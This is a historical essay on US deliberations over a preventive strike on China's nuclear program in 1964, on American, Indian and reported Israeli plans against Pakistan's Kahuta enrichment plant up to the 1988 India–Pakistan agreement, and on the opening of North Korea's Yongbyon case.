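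The only covert method he thought worth considering was parachuting in sabotage teams from Taiwan. He thought a hundred men might briefly overwhelm the guards at a nuclear plant and damage key equipment before Chinese troops killed them. He noted that Taiwan's landing teams customarily went on missions they had almost no chance of surviving. A team would have great difficulty destroying a whole plant, and because the Chinese would tighten security everywhere else after the first raid, teams would have to land at every important site at about the same time. The Chinese might also say nothing and make superficial repairs, leaving American analysts to guess from photographs whether a reactor still worked.

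Robert Johnson saw advantages in a successful attack. It would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's, and it would deny China the prestige and protection of having one. He also thought an early attack would be better than a late one. Once China had tested, other governments would come to accept it as a nuclear power, as they had accepted France. Once it had a stockpile, an attacker could not be sure of destroying all of it and would have to hit airfields and missile sites across the country, which would mean a far larger war.

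The first difficulty was finding the targets. Analysts had identified what they took to be a plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and they suspected that two other areas held plutonium facilities. They expected to have photographs of the whole country within a year, but some would be old, and a plutonium reactor was small enough to miss. Robert Johnson asked how the world would react to "the half-finished U.S. effort" if the Chinese still exploded a bomb after a strike.

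Even a completely successful strike would delay the Chinese program by only a few years, "perhaps four to five" by his estimate. In a paper he wrote that June, he expected the Chinese to rebuild, probably underground and behind stronger air defenses, and the United States would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. An attack could do lasting damage only by destroying the research laboratories, which might look like any other buildings from the air, and probably killing the scientists and engineers as well. He thought the delay would be worthwhile if Washington could use it to change the situation in Asia, but he saw no obvious way to do that.

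He was less worried about retaliation than the Joint Chiefs had been a year earlier. He thought China was very unlikely to answer a conventional raid with nuclear weapons, even if it had some, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to fight over a raid limited to the nuclear plants. But he thought China might attack Taiwan or American bases. If it did so when few governments supported the raid, Washington would have to choose between fighting back, which would do it further political harm, and leaving an attack on an ally unanswered.

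He gave the most weight to the political consequences. An unprovoked attack would confirm what Chinese leaders said about American hostility, and they could present it as a white country's effort to keep non-white countries militarily inferior for good. It would also contradict American officials, who were telling Asians that a Chinese bomb would not matter much.

He also looked for a legal basis for military action and found none. In theory, the nuclear powers could agree to stop making fissile material and to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and could then punish any country that defied them. But France would probably refuse to join, the Soviet Union would not accept an agreement without France, and no government was proposing military sanctions. China would probably have several weapons before negotiations ended.

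He concluded that the importance of a Chinese bomb did not justify actions with "great political costs or high military risks." But if China committed a major act of aggression, he thought the United States could hit the nuclear plants along with other targets, and that a sabotage raid would also be easier to justify.

McGeorge Bundy was not convinced. In February he had written a note on a memo that Burr and Richelson think could support either preventive action or only further study of it. *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, in the Los Angeles Times, took the note as support for a strike. On 20 April Bundy and a colleague complained that Rostow's summary of Robert Johnson's views "defused the issue too much". Rusk nevertheless sent the president a short version, dated 30 April, and advised that preventive action was undesirable except possibly as part of a response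 to major Chinese aggression.

### The lunch of 15 September

Lyndon Johnson had said nothing in public about acting against the Chinese program, but he privately told a reporter from *Time* that he could not let China and Barry Goldwater, his likely Republican opponent, get the bomb at the same time. In early August, satellite photographs showed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur, in the desert of western China, and analysts concluded that China could have a test site ready within two months. On 4 September William Bundy, by then the State Department's top official for East Asia, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would frighten other countries, help the Chinese defend the plants and give Beijing an excuse for its bomb.

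On 15 September Rusk, McCone, McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, discussed China over lunch at the State Department. McCone wanted to send a U-2 over the test site to find out how soon China might test. According to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), Rusk answered that the exact date did not matter for policy because a test was inevitable.

The four men agreed that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the possibility of an American air attack on the nuclear plants if the United States and China began fighting for some other reason. If the Soviet Union was interested, Washington and Moscow might jointly warn China not to test, or even agree to cooperate in preventive military action. Rusk was to see Dobrynin very soon. The four also proposed a U-2 flight from Taiwan. The president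 approved all of this the same day.

This was close to what Robert Johnson had recommended, but nobody has shown that his study caused the decision. The copy of the April study in the president's library has no markings showing that the president saw it or that Bundy read it. Burr thinks it may have been influential. The Diplomat agrees but calls its direct effect impossible to establish. Rusk may well have been the link between the study and the decision, since he had liked the 1963 study, sent the president the summary, and hosted the lunch. The advisers did ignore Robert Johnson's judgment that the Soviets were highly unlikely to consent to an attack.

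They may have seen new reason for hope. On the day of the lunch, Khrushchev threatened to use "up-to-date weapons of annihilation" to defend the Soviet borders in the Far East, which Mao had questioned. It was the first Soviet nuclear threat against China. Rusk's calendar lists two appointments with Dobrynin in the following two weeks, but no American record of a conversation about China survives from either. McGeorge Bundy saw Dobrynin on 25 September and proposed a private talk about the Chinese bomb, as he had in May 1963. Dobrynin admitted that the quarrel with China was deep and blamed it on Mao's "personal megalomania". But he seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted, saying that it had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States and that his government did not care about its psychological effect in Asia.

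That effectively ended the argument about a strike before the test. Burr and Richelson do not know whether the White House was still interested in sabotage. But when Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations, raised the subject of the nuclear plants that month, White House staff told him "to keep his mouth shut."

Johnson made his decision seven weeks before the election. He was campaigning as the candidate of peace and portraying Goldwater as reckless, and a raid on China would have undermined that campaign. Burr and Richelson doubt that anyone can tell how much this influenced him. He did authorize the approach to Dobrynin, which could in principle have led to a joint attack with the Soviets before the vote, though he may have expected them to refuse. He still did not strike after winning in November, but by then China had tested.

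The evidence on Vietnam is stronger, because Johnson's conduct there was consistent over a longer period. He feared that losing South Vietnam would benefit China, but he was determined to avoid another war with China like the one in Korea. On 2 November, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the Chinese nuclear program was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, which made the plants worth attacking if heavy bombing of North Vietnam began. When Johnson escalated the war in 1965, he deliberately avoided steps that might bring China in. The Diplomat adds that he worried mainly about China's enormous manpower in conversations with his military advisers, and a few Chinese nuclear weapons would hardly change that threat.

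### What analysts thought they were looking at

American forecasts of the first test changed repeatedly. In April 1962 analysts moved the expected date back from 1963, perhaps by several years. The Air Force dissented in a draft at the end of that year, predicting a test in 1963 or 1964. The July 1963 estimate gave early 1964 as the earliest date, with late 1964 or 1965 more likely if the Chinese ran into normal difficulties. In the national estimate of 26 August 1964, written after a satellite had photographed the test tower, analysts judged that China would not test until after the end of the year.

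All these forecasts were based on the assumption that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium. Every earlier nuclear power had started with it, and a simple plutonium bomb needs much less fissile material than a uranium one. In 1962 the analysts still considered plutonium highly likely, although they had no evidence that China was building a plant to make it. When a U-2 photographed Baotou in March 1963, the analysts saw elaborate security and a layout like that of a French plutonium reactor, and concluded that they had found the plant.

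American officials also misjudged the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated in July 1963 that the building could hold about 1,800 compressor stages, while weapons-grade uranium would take 4,000. If every stage raised the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by the same factor, a plant that needed 4,000 stages to reach 90 percent would reach only about 15 percent with 1,800, so Lanzhou could not produce uranium for a bomb without a large extension. Robert Johnson wrote in October 1963 that the plant would not be in production before 1966, and more probably not until 1968 or 1969.

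| | American estimate, August 1964 | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Material for the first bomb | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
| Baotou | A reactor making plutonium | A factory making uranium tetrafluoride, used in preparing uranium for enrichment |
| Lanzhou | Behind schedule | Producing highly enriched uranium since January 1964 |
| Jiuquan, in the northwest | Not counted as a source of bomb material | Workers made the bomb's nuclear parts there in April and assembled a device in August |
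| Lop Nur | A test site, ready in about two months | The same |
| First test | After the end of 1964 | 16 October 1964 |

The August estimate followed from the error about Baotou. Analysts thought the reactor there had started up early in 1964 and that the Chinese would need at least 18 months, and more likely 24, to turn its fuel into a bomb. That put the first test in mid-1965 at the earliest. The finished tower at Lop Nur was hard to reconcile with that date, because test crews do not normally install delicate instruments in a desert a year early. The analysts recognized this and suggested that the Chinese might have started building well ahead because the site was so remote. They also allowed that China might have another source of fissile material that they had not found.

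Several people outside the group that wrote the estimate came closer to the truth. Albert and Richard Latter, two nuclear advisers to the government, told the CIA's head of science that his analysts were wrong to assume China would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, argued that nobody would build such a tower without planning a test, and he believed an agent's report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the leader of Mali to expect one in October. Taiwan's intelligence service had thought Lanzhou was operating as early as 1963, but apparently nobody in Washington believed it. On 11 September Dobrynin said the Chinese could test at almost any time. McCone overrode his analysts and told NATO representatives that month to expect a test within sixty days.

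On 15 October, CIA scientists reversed the August judgment. They thought a test could occur at any time and would probably come within six to eight months. China tested the next day. American aircraft flying from Japan collected debris from the cloud, and on 20 October Seaborg told the cabinet that, to the Atomic Energy Commission's surprise, the bomb had used uranium-235. It was an implosion device, not the simpler gun design. In November the State Department's intelligence bureau was still trying to work out where the uranium had come from, since it thought Lanzhou had not been running long enough and that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to have supplied any. In December a U-2 with infrared sensors confirmed that Lanzhou was operating.

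A commando raid on Baotou in the spring of 1964 would have hit a chemical factory. Lanzhou, some 700 kilometers to the southwest, would have gone on enriching uranium, and the workers at Jiuquan would have gone on making the bomb's parts. Baotou was still a plausible target at the time. Analysts believed it was China's only source of bomb material, and Robert Johnson doubted that the Chinese could ever finish Lanzhou. Kennedy had asked Chiang Ching-kuo about Baotou by name, and Johnson thought a team from Taiwan could conceivably destroy it.

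Losing Baotou might have hurt the program later by cutting the supply of tetrafluoride, but it would not necessarily have delayed the first test. An institute near Beijing, which the CIA did not know was involved, produced ten tons of uranium hexafluoride for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. That amount contains about 6.8 tons of uranium, including some 48 kilograms of uranium-235. Recovering a little over half of the uranium-235 would have yielded 25 kilograms, the IAEA's threshold for a first bomb.

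After a raid, American analysts would probably have reported that China had lost its plutonium and would need years to recover. The explosion at Lop Nur that autumn would then have shown that the attack had achieved nothing, as Robert Johnson had feared. Johnson rightly doubted that analysts had found every target, but he did not suspect that they had also misidentified one of the two plants on their list.

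### After the test

The Chinese government announced the test the same day. It said it wanted to break the superpowers' monopoly on nuclear weapons, that it would never use them first, and that all countries should give them up. Lyndon Johnson answered within hours with a statement that played down the test and repeated American promises to defend Asian countries. State Department officials had prepared the statement well in advance.

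Johnson's officials had also tried to keep the test from coming as a surprise. In *The Handling of a Possible Chinese Communist Nuclear Test* (Rostow 1964), Rostow proposed that a senior official say publicly that the government expected a test, and on 29 September the State Department announced that one might come soon. Several ambassadors later told Rusk that the warning had been very useful, according to State Department records. Officials found no panic in East Asia outside Taiwan, and some pride that an Asian country had built a bomb. Rusk was disappointed that other countries did not condemn China more strongly.

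The test shocked Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek had played down warnings from his own intelligence service and from the Americans. It was a severe blow to his hopes of returning to the mainland. On 24 October, by Burr and Richelson's account, he told Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, that no amount of explanation could undo the test's effect on Asians. He asked the United States to give his government the means to destroy China's nuclear plants before China had missiles that could deliver its bombs. He and his wife repeated the demand in the following months. Rusk replied, as Robert Johnson had argued, that China would be cautious so as not to lose its nuclear facilities. Rusk, like McNamara and the president, was far more interested in keeping China out of the Vietnam War.

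Some American officials still disagreed with Robert Johnson. Nine days before the test, the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs predicted in a paper that by 1980 any serious conflict with China would mean thinking about "a possible 100 million U.S. deaths". Burr treats the paper as an outlier because it assumed very rapid growth in Chinese forces.

George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made a more careful case in a paper of 14 December 1964, which reviewed the arguments for attacking China's nuclear plants. He served on the staff of a panel led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. The president had asked the panel after the test to recommend ways to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. One radical program before it included a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, the withdrawal of many tactical nuclear weapons from Europe, a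 blockade of France's test sites in the Pacific, and possibly an attack on the Chinese plants.

Rathjens and Robert Johnson disagreed about how to measure the danger. Robert Johnson compared what each country could do to the other, and by that measure China would remain hopelessly behind. Rathjens looked at the worst case and argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would devastate the United States far more than a similar loss would devastate China. On that view, even a few Chinese missiles would be a grave threat, however many the United States had. Robert Johnson had considered this point in both his studies. He granted that the United States might be unwilling to risk that much damage over a minor issue, but thought China so unlikely to fire first that the threat would carry little weight. His conclusion relied on a judgment about what Chinese leaders would choose, which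 nobody could prove in 1964.

Robert Johnson and Rathjens both thought that destroying the Chinese plants would reduce the pressure on India and Japan to build bombs. Johnson thought this benefit did not outweigh the political damage. Rathjens thought Johnson had given too little weight to the benefit in the near term, when Indian leaders in particular were making up their minds. China's test strengthened Rathjens's argument by giving India a reason to build a bomb. It also weakened the case for a strike, because bombing the plants could not take away China's knowledge of how to build a working bomb.

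Rathjens wanted the government to consider attacking the plants, or at least to discuss the possibility with the Soviet Union. Gilpatric was interested in rolling back the Chinese program, but other members of the panel opposed the idea. In its report of 21 January 1965, the panel called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and for drawing China into arms control agreements, and did not propose an attack.

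## Kahuta: American, Indian and Israeli plans, 1979–88

The treaty that Gilpatric's panel had called for, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons that joined it promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept inspection. Neither India nor Pakistan joined. After India defeated Pakistan in the war of 1971, Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device.

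American intelligence analysts assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium, as they had assumed about China. American diplomats therefore concentrated on stopping France from selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and France canceled the sale in 1978. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the analysts paid little attention to uranium. In 1974 they thought it very unlikely that any country could run a centrifuge program without the United States noticing. In April 1978 a CIA study that did not discuss enrichment concluded that even a crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away". By then, Pakistani agents had been buying centrifuge parts in Europe for about a year.

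The American side is much better documented than the Indian and Israeli sides, because Washington has declassified many of its papers on Kahuta and neither India nor Israel has published anything comparable. Most of what is known about their plans comes from a book by two journalists, one scholar's report of a secret study, and American officials' remarks about what India and Israel might do.

### How Washington found the plant

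In March 1978 a British embassy official told the State Department that Pakistan had placed a suspicious order with a British firm for inverters, which can supply the high-frequency current that centrifuge motors need. "We didn't even know what an inverter was," a State Department official later told the Washington Post. Britain tightened its export rules in October, but the firm had already shipped 31 inverter systems, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to make their own. *Maintain Impediments* (Burr 2019) recounts how American officials pieced the program together in stages, with crucial help from French and British intelligence. In January 1979 analysts warned that Pakistan might already have the main missing components for a centrifuge plant. They expected Pakistan to be able to test a uranium weapon by 1983, or more likely 1984.

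The plant was at Kahuta, about 37 kilometers from Islamabad. On 24 January the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, confronted General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977. By Hummel's later account, he showed Zia satellite photographs of the site. Zia called the information "absolutely ridiculous" and invited American experts to inspect any place they liked, but his foreign ministry then refused to let them in. In March, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher flew to Pakistan for talks. Hummel told his British and French colleagues afterward that neither Zia nor his foreign minister, Agha Shahi, had denied trying to build a bomb. During the talks, Christopher passed an aide a question asking whether he would seek nuclear weapons if he were president of Pakistan, and the aide answered, "Yes, but I would be acting irrationally."

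American law required the government to stop aid to any country that imported enrichment technology without accepting inspection. On 6 April the State Department announced that the government had stopped aid to Pakistan. Officials also considered security guarantees, a mediator, a treaty between India and Pakistan, and a $290 million aid package that one of them called a buy-off. NonproArchive's *Carter Admin Told Pakistan It Knew About Its Enrichment Program; Discussed Weapons* summarizes a 19 March memorandum from the secretary of state to President Jimmy Carter, which covered aid, sanctions and talks between India and Pakistan. The declassified papers from that spring do not list force as an option, though censors have removed parts of several.

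In June 1979 the American ambassador in New Delhi asked India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, how he would respond to a Pakistani nuclear test. According to the ambassador's cable, Desai answered that a test, or even evidence that one was coming, would lead him to act immediately "to smash it." This is the best-documented Indian threat of the period, because the ambassador reported it within days. Desai lost office the next month.

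CIA analysts took the danger of an Indian strike seriously but did not expect one soon. In July one of them wrote that India would probably improve its ability to attack Pakistan's nuclear plants. He expected India to consider air strikes only if Pakistan was about to get a bomb or a stockpile of fissile material that an attacker could not destroy. He thought either would take at least two years.

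### The leak of August 1979

In June, Gerard Smith, Carter's special envoy on nuclear proliferation, began leading an interagency group to look for a new policy. On 12 August the New York Times published an article by Richard Burt on the group's work. Its report that officials had contemplated action against the plant angered the Pakistani government. The Press's *Zia denies that Pakistan plans nuclear weapon* (1979) reported from Islamabad that Zia denied planning a weapon and complained of intense American pressure.

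The Washington Post followed with a long article by Don Oberdorfer, which is attached to the CIA's *Staff Meeting Minutes of 27 August 1979* (1979). Oberdorfer's sources "tacitly" acknowledged that, early in the group's work, officials had discussed covert action to disable the plant, but they said the group had dismissed it without serious consideration. He also wrote that India and Israel could each destroy the plant by bombing or with commandos. American officials thought such an attack unlikely but would not rule it out. At the meeting that morning, CIA officials agreed that the article posed no problem for the agency, and Frank Carlucci, the deputy director, called Oberdorfer one of the more "responsible" journalists.

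The anonymous officials may have said the idea went nowhere in order to calm an ally, but on 14 September Charles Van Doren, who ran the nonproliferation bureau of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave much the same account in a secret session of the government's advisory committee on arms control. Its members included McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's go-between with Dobrynin on China. Van Doren told the committee that Washington did not have "preemptive plans" (he meant preventive ones) under "active consideration". According to the National Security Archive's summary of the session, he also talked about "apparent Israeli consideration of military action against Pakistan". Rediff reports that he said the United States had not discussed any such plans with Israel.

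Someone probably did propose sabotage in the summer of 1979, and officials seem to have dropped the idea quickly. Van Doren's phrase "active consideration" could mean that they had shelved a plan, but nothing comparable to the Joint Chiefs' 1963 air plan for China has been found. The evidence for Israeli interest is weaker. It comes from a later summary of what one American official said, and the summary calls the Israeli consideration only "apparent".

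### Pakistan becomes an ally

American pressure on Pakistan peaked that autumn. According to a secondhand account of their October meeting, Smith told Shahi that Pakistan was "entering the valley of death" because India "can utterly destroy you." Shahi answered that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it, not in using it. On 21 November a crowd burned down the American embassy in Islamabad after a false rumor that the United States was behind an attack on the Grand Mosque in Mecca. Four people died at the embassy.

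Five weeks later, Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. The United States wanted to arm the Afghan resistance, and Pakistan had a long border with Afghanistan and a government willing to pass on weapons. Iran, the other obvious route, was holding American diplomats hostage. In January 1980 Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue "aside for the time being" and concentrate on strengthening Pakistan, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". Ronald Reagan offered a package worth billions of dollars, and in December 1981 his government agreed to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighter-bombers. Congress suspended the aid ban for five years, provided that Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon.

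American officials had dismissed the idea of attacking Kahuta months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Diplomats had also begun to lower their aims by June 1979, when they conceded in a State Department cable that efforts to keep nuclear technology out of South Asia had "reached a dead end" and proposed persuading Pakistan not to test. Officials kept trying to block exports to Kahuta, believing this could delay the program. The invasion mainly removed most of the remaining diplomatic pressure on Pakistan and gave Washington a strong reason to oppose an attack by anyone else. An Indian or Israeli raid might have started a war between India and Pakistan, closing the supply route to Afghanistan.

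Pakistani officials knew that the United States valued their cooperation in Afghanistan. Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, reportedly warned American legislators that cutting aid could endanger it.

The Reagan administration still needed Congress to keep paying, so it needed Pakistan to avoid an open scandal. In July 1982 Reagan sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" of Pakistani orders for weapon components. Zia denied everything. Walters reported that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. In November Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Reagan that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his promises. Shultz listed an Indian or Israeli attack among the dangers of letting the program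 continue, but he plainly wanted to go no further than a warning.

### The Indian plans

India received its first Jaguars, low-flying British-French strike aircraft, in 1979. Shahi had complained to Christopher that March about the planes' ability to attack at night, and Pakistan soon began to defend Kahuta. *An H-bomb and a hi-jacked lorry*, a December 1979 Sunday Times report in a New Zealand newspaper (archived on Papers Past), described Mirage fighters on constant alert near the site. By April 1980 CIA analysts knew that Pakistan was strengthening the plant's air defenses.

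In June 1981, the month Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Indian Air Force studied whether it could attack Kahuta. Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta* reports that W. P. S. Sidhu, an Indian security scholar, first disclosed the study in 1996. The brief study concluded that the air force could "attack and neutralise" the plant but that a full-scale war with Pakistan would probably follow. India has not released the study, but Sidhu's account is specific and unsensational, and air forces commonly do such studies.

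Indira Gandhi returned as India's prime minister in January 1980. In June 1981 State Department analysts thought India unlikely to strike because Pakistan defended its nuclear facilities well and an attack might antagonize China. In September the CIA sent the State Department a special estimate, which predicted that Gandhi would wait to see whether Pakistan tested a device and kept making material for weapons. According to the estimate, a strike would bring a "severe" international reaction, and China might intervene on Pakistan's side. India could instead build more nuclear weapons than Pakistan.

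The estimate also reported that some Indian defense officials were wondering whether to attack before Pakistan received its American F-16s, which would give it a much better fighter for defending Kahuta and an aircraft suited to carrying a nuclear weapon. Washington had announced the sale on 14 September, intending to make Pakistan feel secure enough to do without the bomb, but the sale also gave India a reason to attack soon. The first three F-16s landed in Pakistan on 15 January 1983, according to Dawn's *A leaf from history defending Kahuta*.

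### The reported raid from Jamnagar

*Deception*, a 2007 book by the investigative journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, gives the most detailed account of an attack plan. According to Dawn's summary, Indian officers secretly visited Israel in February 1983 to buy electronic equipment for defeating Kahuta's air defenses. India and Israel did not have full diplomatic relations then, but their intelligence services were in contact.

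That autumn, according to the book, Munir Ahmad Khan met Raja Ramanna, the director of India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre at Trombay, in Vienna and warned him that if India hit Kahuta, Pakistan would attack Trombay. India suspended its plans. Israel then offered to carry out the raid, with aircraft flying from the Indian base at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, and refueling at another base in northern India. Gandhi approved this in March 1984. The CIA tipped off Zia, and the State Department told India that "the US will be responsive if India persists." Gandhi called off the operation, over the protests of military planners in New Delhi and Jerusalem.

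The route is geographically plausible. Kahuta is about 3,600 kilometers from Tel Aviv, more than three times the distance Israeli pilots had flown to Osirak, so Israel would have needed a much closer base. Jamnagar is about 1,300 kilometers from Kahuta, still somewhat farther than the flight to Osirak, which would explain the refueling stop. A military planner would probably have chosen a similar route, but so would a journalist or a retired officer with a map, so its plausibility is weak evidence that the plan existed.

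The Trombay threat is also plausible, and it would have badly frightened an Indian government. Bombing Kahuta would have released little radioactivity, but Trombay had an operating reactor and a reprocessing plant on the edge of Mumbai, so a bomb there could have contaminated a city of more than eight million people. Mumbai is roughly 900 kilometers from Karachi, close to the limit for an F-16 carrying bombs, and Pakistan had only a few F-16s in late 1983. But even a small chance of one getting through might have been enough to deter India, since a strike on Kahuta could at most have delayed Pakistan's program.

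The threat also makes the next part of the story harder to believe. If fear for Trombay stopped India from bombing Kahuta in the autumn of 1983, it should also have stopped India from lending Israel an air base a few months later, because Pakistan would have seen the aircraft arriving from Indian territory. Robert Johnson made the same point about Taiwan in 1964, when he wrote that everyone would know who was behind a raid by its air force. Gandhi may have thought that Israeli involvement would soften the American reaction, but Dawn's summary of the book does not mention this.

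### Why the raid never happened

A different account came from Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer who worked on Pakistan's nuclear program. In November 2025 he told the Indian news agency ANI that a joint Indian and Israeli attack on Kahuta could have "solved a lot of problems", as The Jerusalem Post reported. He said that Gandhi "did not approve" it, and called that a shame. He did not mention an American tip-off. The accounts differ on what Gandhi decided and on why the raid did not happen:

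| Account | What Gandhi did | What prevented the raid | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Scott-Clark, in Dawn | Approved an Israeli-led raid in March 1984, then canceled it | American warnings to Pakistan and India | A journalists' investigation more than 20 years later |
| Barlow, in The Jerusalem Post | Did not approve it | Her refusal | Secondhand knowledge, recalled about 40 years later |
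| American analysts, in Wilson Center documents | Expected to wait and see | Pakistani defenses, China and the risk of radiation | Assessments written in 1981 and 1984 |

Barlow acknowledged that he knew little. He joined the CIA in 1985, after the events, and said he had heard about the plan "at some point" but "didn't get my teeth into it because it never happened." He speculated that Reagan would have been furious with Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, for interfering with the war in Afghanistan. But Begin left office in October 1983, so Barlow was either thinking of an earlier plan than the one in the book or had the dates wrong.

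Gandhi might have let her officers prepare a raid and then refused the final order, which people at some distance from the decision could have remembered as either approval or refusal. That would reconcile the two stories, except on the American role. According to the book, Washington actively stopped the raid. Barlow's account leaves open the possibility that Gandhi decided for her own reasons, though she surely considered how Washington would react.

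The State Department document closest in time to the supposed approval is an analysis from 10 February 1984. The analyst reviewed the rumors of an Indian attack and thought one unlikely because of the serious risks for India, including "deadly radiation poisoning". Bombing Kahuta alone could hardly have caused that, so the analyst was probably thinking of strikes on reactors, either in Pakistan or, in retaliation, in India. American analysts could have missed a secret plan, as they had missed a good deal about Kahuta. But a month before Gandhi is supposed to have agreed to an attack, officials in Washington did not know of India being close to one.

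The 1981 study seems well established, and the Trombay warning is credible. Contacts with Israel about equipment probably took place. It is much less certain that Gandhi formally approved an Israeli raid in March 1984, and no document released so far confirms that he did.

### What Washington told Zia in 1984

The American documents confirm part of the book's story. According to Brookings, State Department papers from 1984 and 1985 show that the United States warned Pakistan about an Indian attack on Kahuta. The papers do not establish whether the warning concerned a particular operation. It may instead have been part of Washington's effort to persuade Zia to limit his program, in which the danger from India was one of its better arguments. Smith had made the same argument to Shahi in 1979, before any reported plan for a raid.

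The limits Washington set are better documented. When Zia visited in December 1982, Reagan told him that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology to others, violate international safeguards, or reprocess fuel outside them. American officials repeated these points in a note in May 1984. In September Reagan added that enriching uranium above 5 percent would be as serious as reprocessing outside safeguards.

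Five percent is a typical level for power reactor fuel, but it was a weak limit. Enriching natural uranium to 5 percent takes about 70 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. The early stages take the most work because the plant still has to handle large amounts of uranium-238. Pakistan could therefore have obeyed Reagan's limit, stockpiled uranium enriched to 5 percent, and still done most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

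Pakistan did not obey the 5 percent limit on enrichment. In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that Pakistan had been enriching beyond it and could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one or more devices. He wrote that Zia "has lied to us again" and urged Reagan to make Zia choose between American aid and the enrichment program, but Reagan did not. In 1984 American customs agents had arrested a Pakistani buyer in Houston for trying to smuggle out krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015) recounts that he got off with deportation after a plea bargain.

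Washington warned Zia about India while supplying him with F-16s and billions of dollars in aid. Whatever it intended, the warnings gave him good reason to strengthen Kahuta's defenses but little to stop enriching uranium there.

### The agreement of 1988

Indira Gandhi's bodyguards murdered her in October 1984, and her son Rajiv succeeded her. In December 1985 he and Zia agreed orally that neither country would attack the other's nuclear facilities. In the winter of 1986–87 India held a huge military exercise, Brasstacks, near the border, and Pakistan moved its own forces in response. The historian George Perkovich writes that Rajiv Gandhi discussed a preemptive attack on Pakistan's forces and nuclear facilities with a few advisers. The army chief argued that India could protect its cities, but he could not explain how. An adviser who thought a war would cost too much won the argument.

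On 31 December 1988, during Rajiv Gandhi's visit to Islamabad, India and Pakistan put the promise in writing. Zia had died that August, and Benazir Bhutto, whose father had started the program, was now prime minister. Each side agreed not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other country. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories, and other places that hold nuclear material or significant amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government must give the other a list of its facilities with their latitude and longitude.

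The agreement's ban on encouraging or taking part in an attack would have barred India from lending Jamnagar to Israel. But the agreement binds only India and Pakistan, so Israel remained free to attack Kahuta if it could find another way to reach it. The agreement provides for no inspections, and each government decides which sites go on its list. After the first exchange of lists, in 1992, there were reports that both had left out an enrichment site.

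The agreement entered into force in January 1991, and the two governments have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including after the 1999 Kargil war and the 2019 air strikes. They exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after four days of fighting in which each country bombed or fired missiles at the other's air bases. Before that fighting, India suspended a treaty on the rivers they share, and Pakistan threatened to suspend all its agreements with India.

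Exchanging lists is easy and does not show that either side trusts the other. On the night before Pakistan's first nuclear tests in May 1998, its foreign ministry summoned the Indian envoy and accused India of preparing to attack its nuclear facilities, although the agreement had been in force for seven years. During the fighting in May 2025, rumors spread that India had hit the Kirana Hills, near an air base at Sargodha, where Pakistan is thought to have stored nuclear weapons. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the IAEA said no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation. Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear facilities. That was also true before 1988, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the agreement and how much from the fear of retaliation that Munir Ahmad Khan was counting on in Vienna.

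## Yongbyon and the war that was feared, 1989–94

Unlike India and Pakistan, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signing in December 1985 under Soviet pressure. The treaty gave it 18 months to accept IAEA inspections, but it took more than six years. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Berry, 1995), a study for the US Air Force, attributes part of the delay to the agency first sending the wrong forms. North Korean officials also set conditions. They wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea and to end Team Spirit, a large annual exercise with South Korean forces.

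President George H. W. Bush met the first condition in September 1991, when he announced the withdrawal of American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad. The allies also canceled Team Spirit for 1992. On 31 December 1991 the two Koreas signed a declaration promising to have no nuclear weapons and no enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea was then building a 180-meter-long reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and had already separated some plutonium there.

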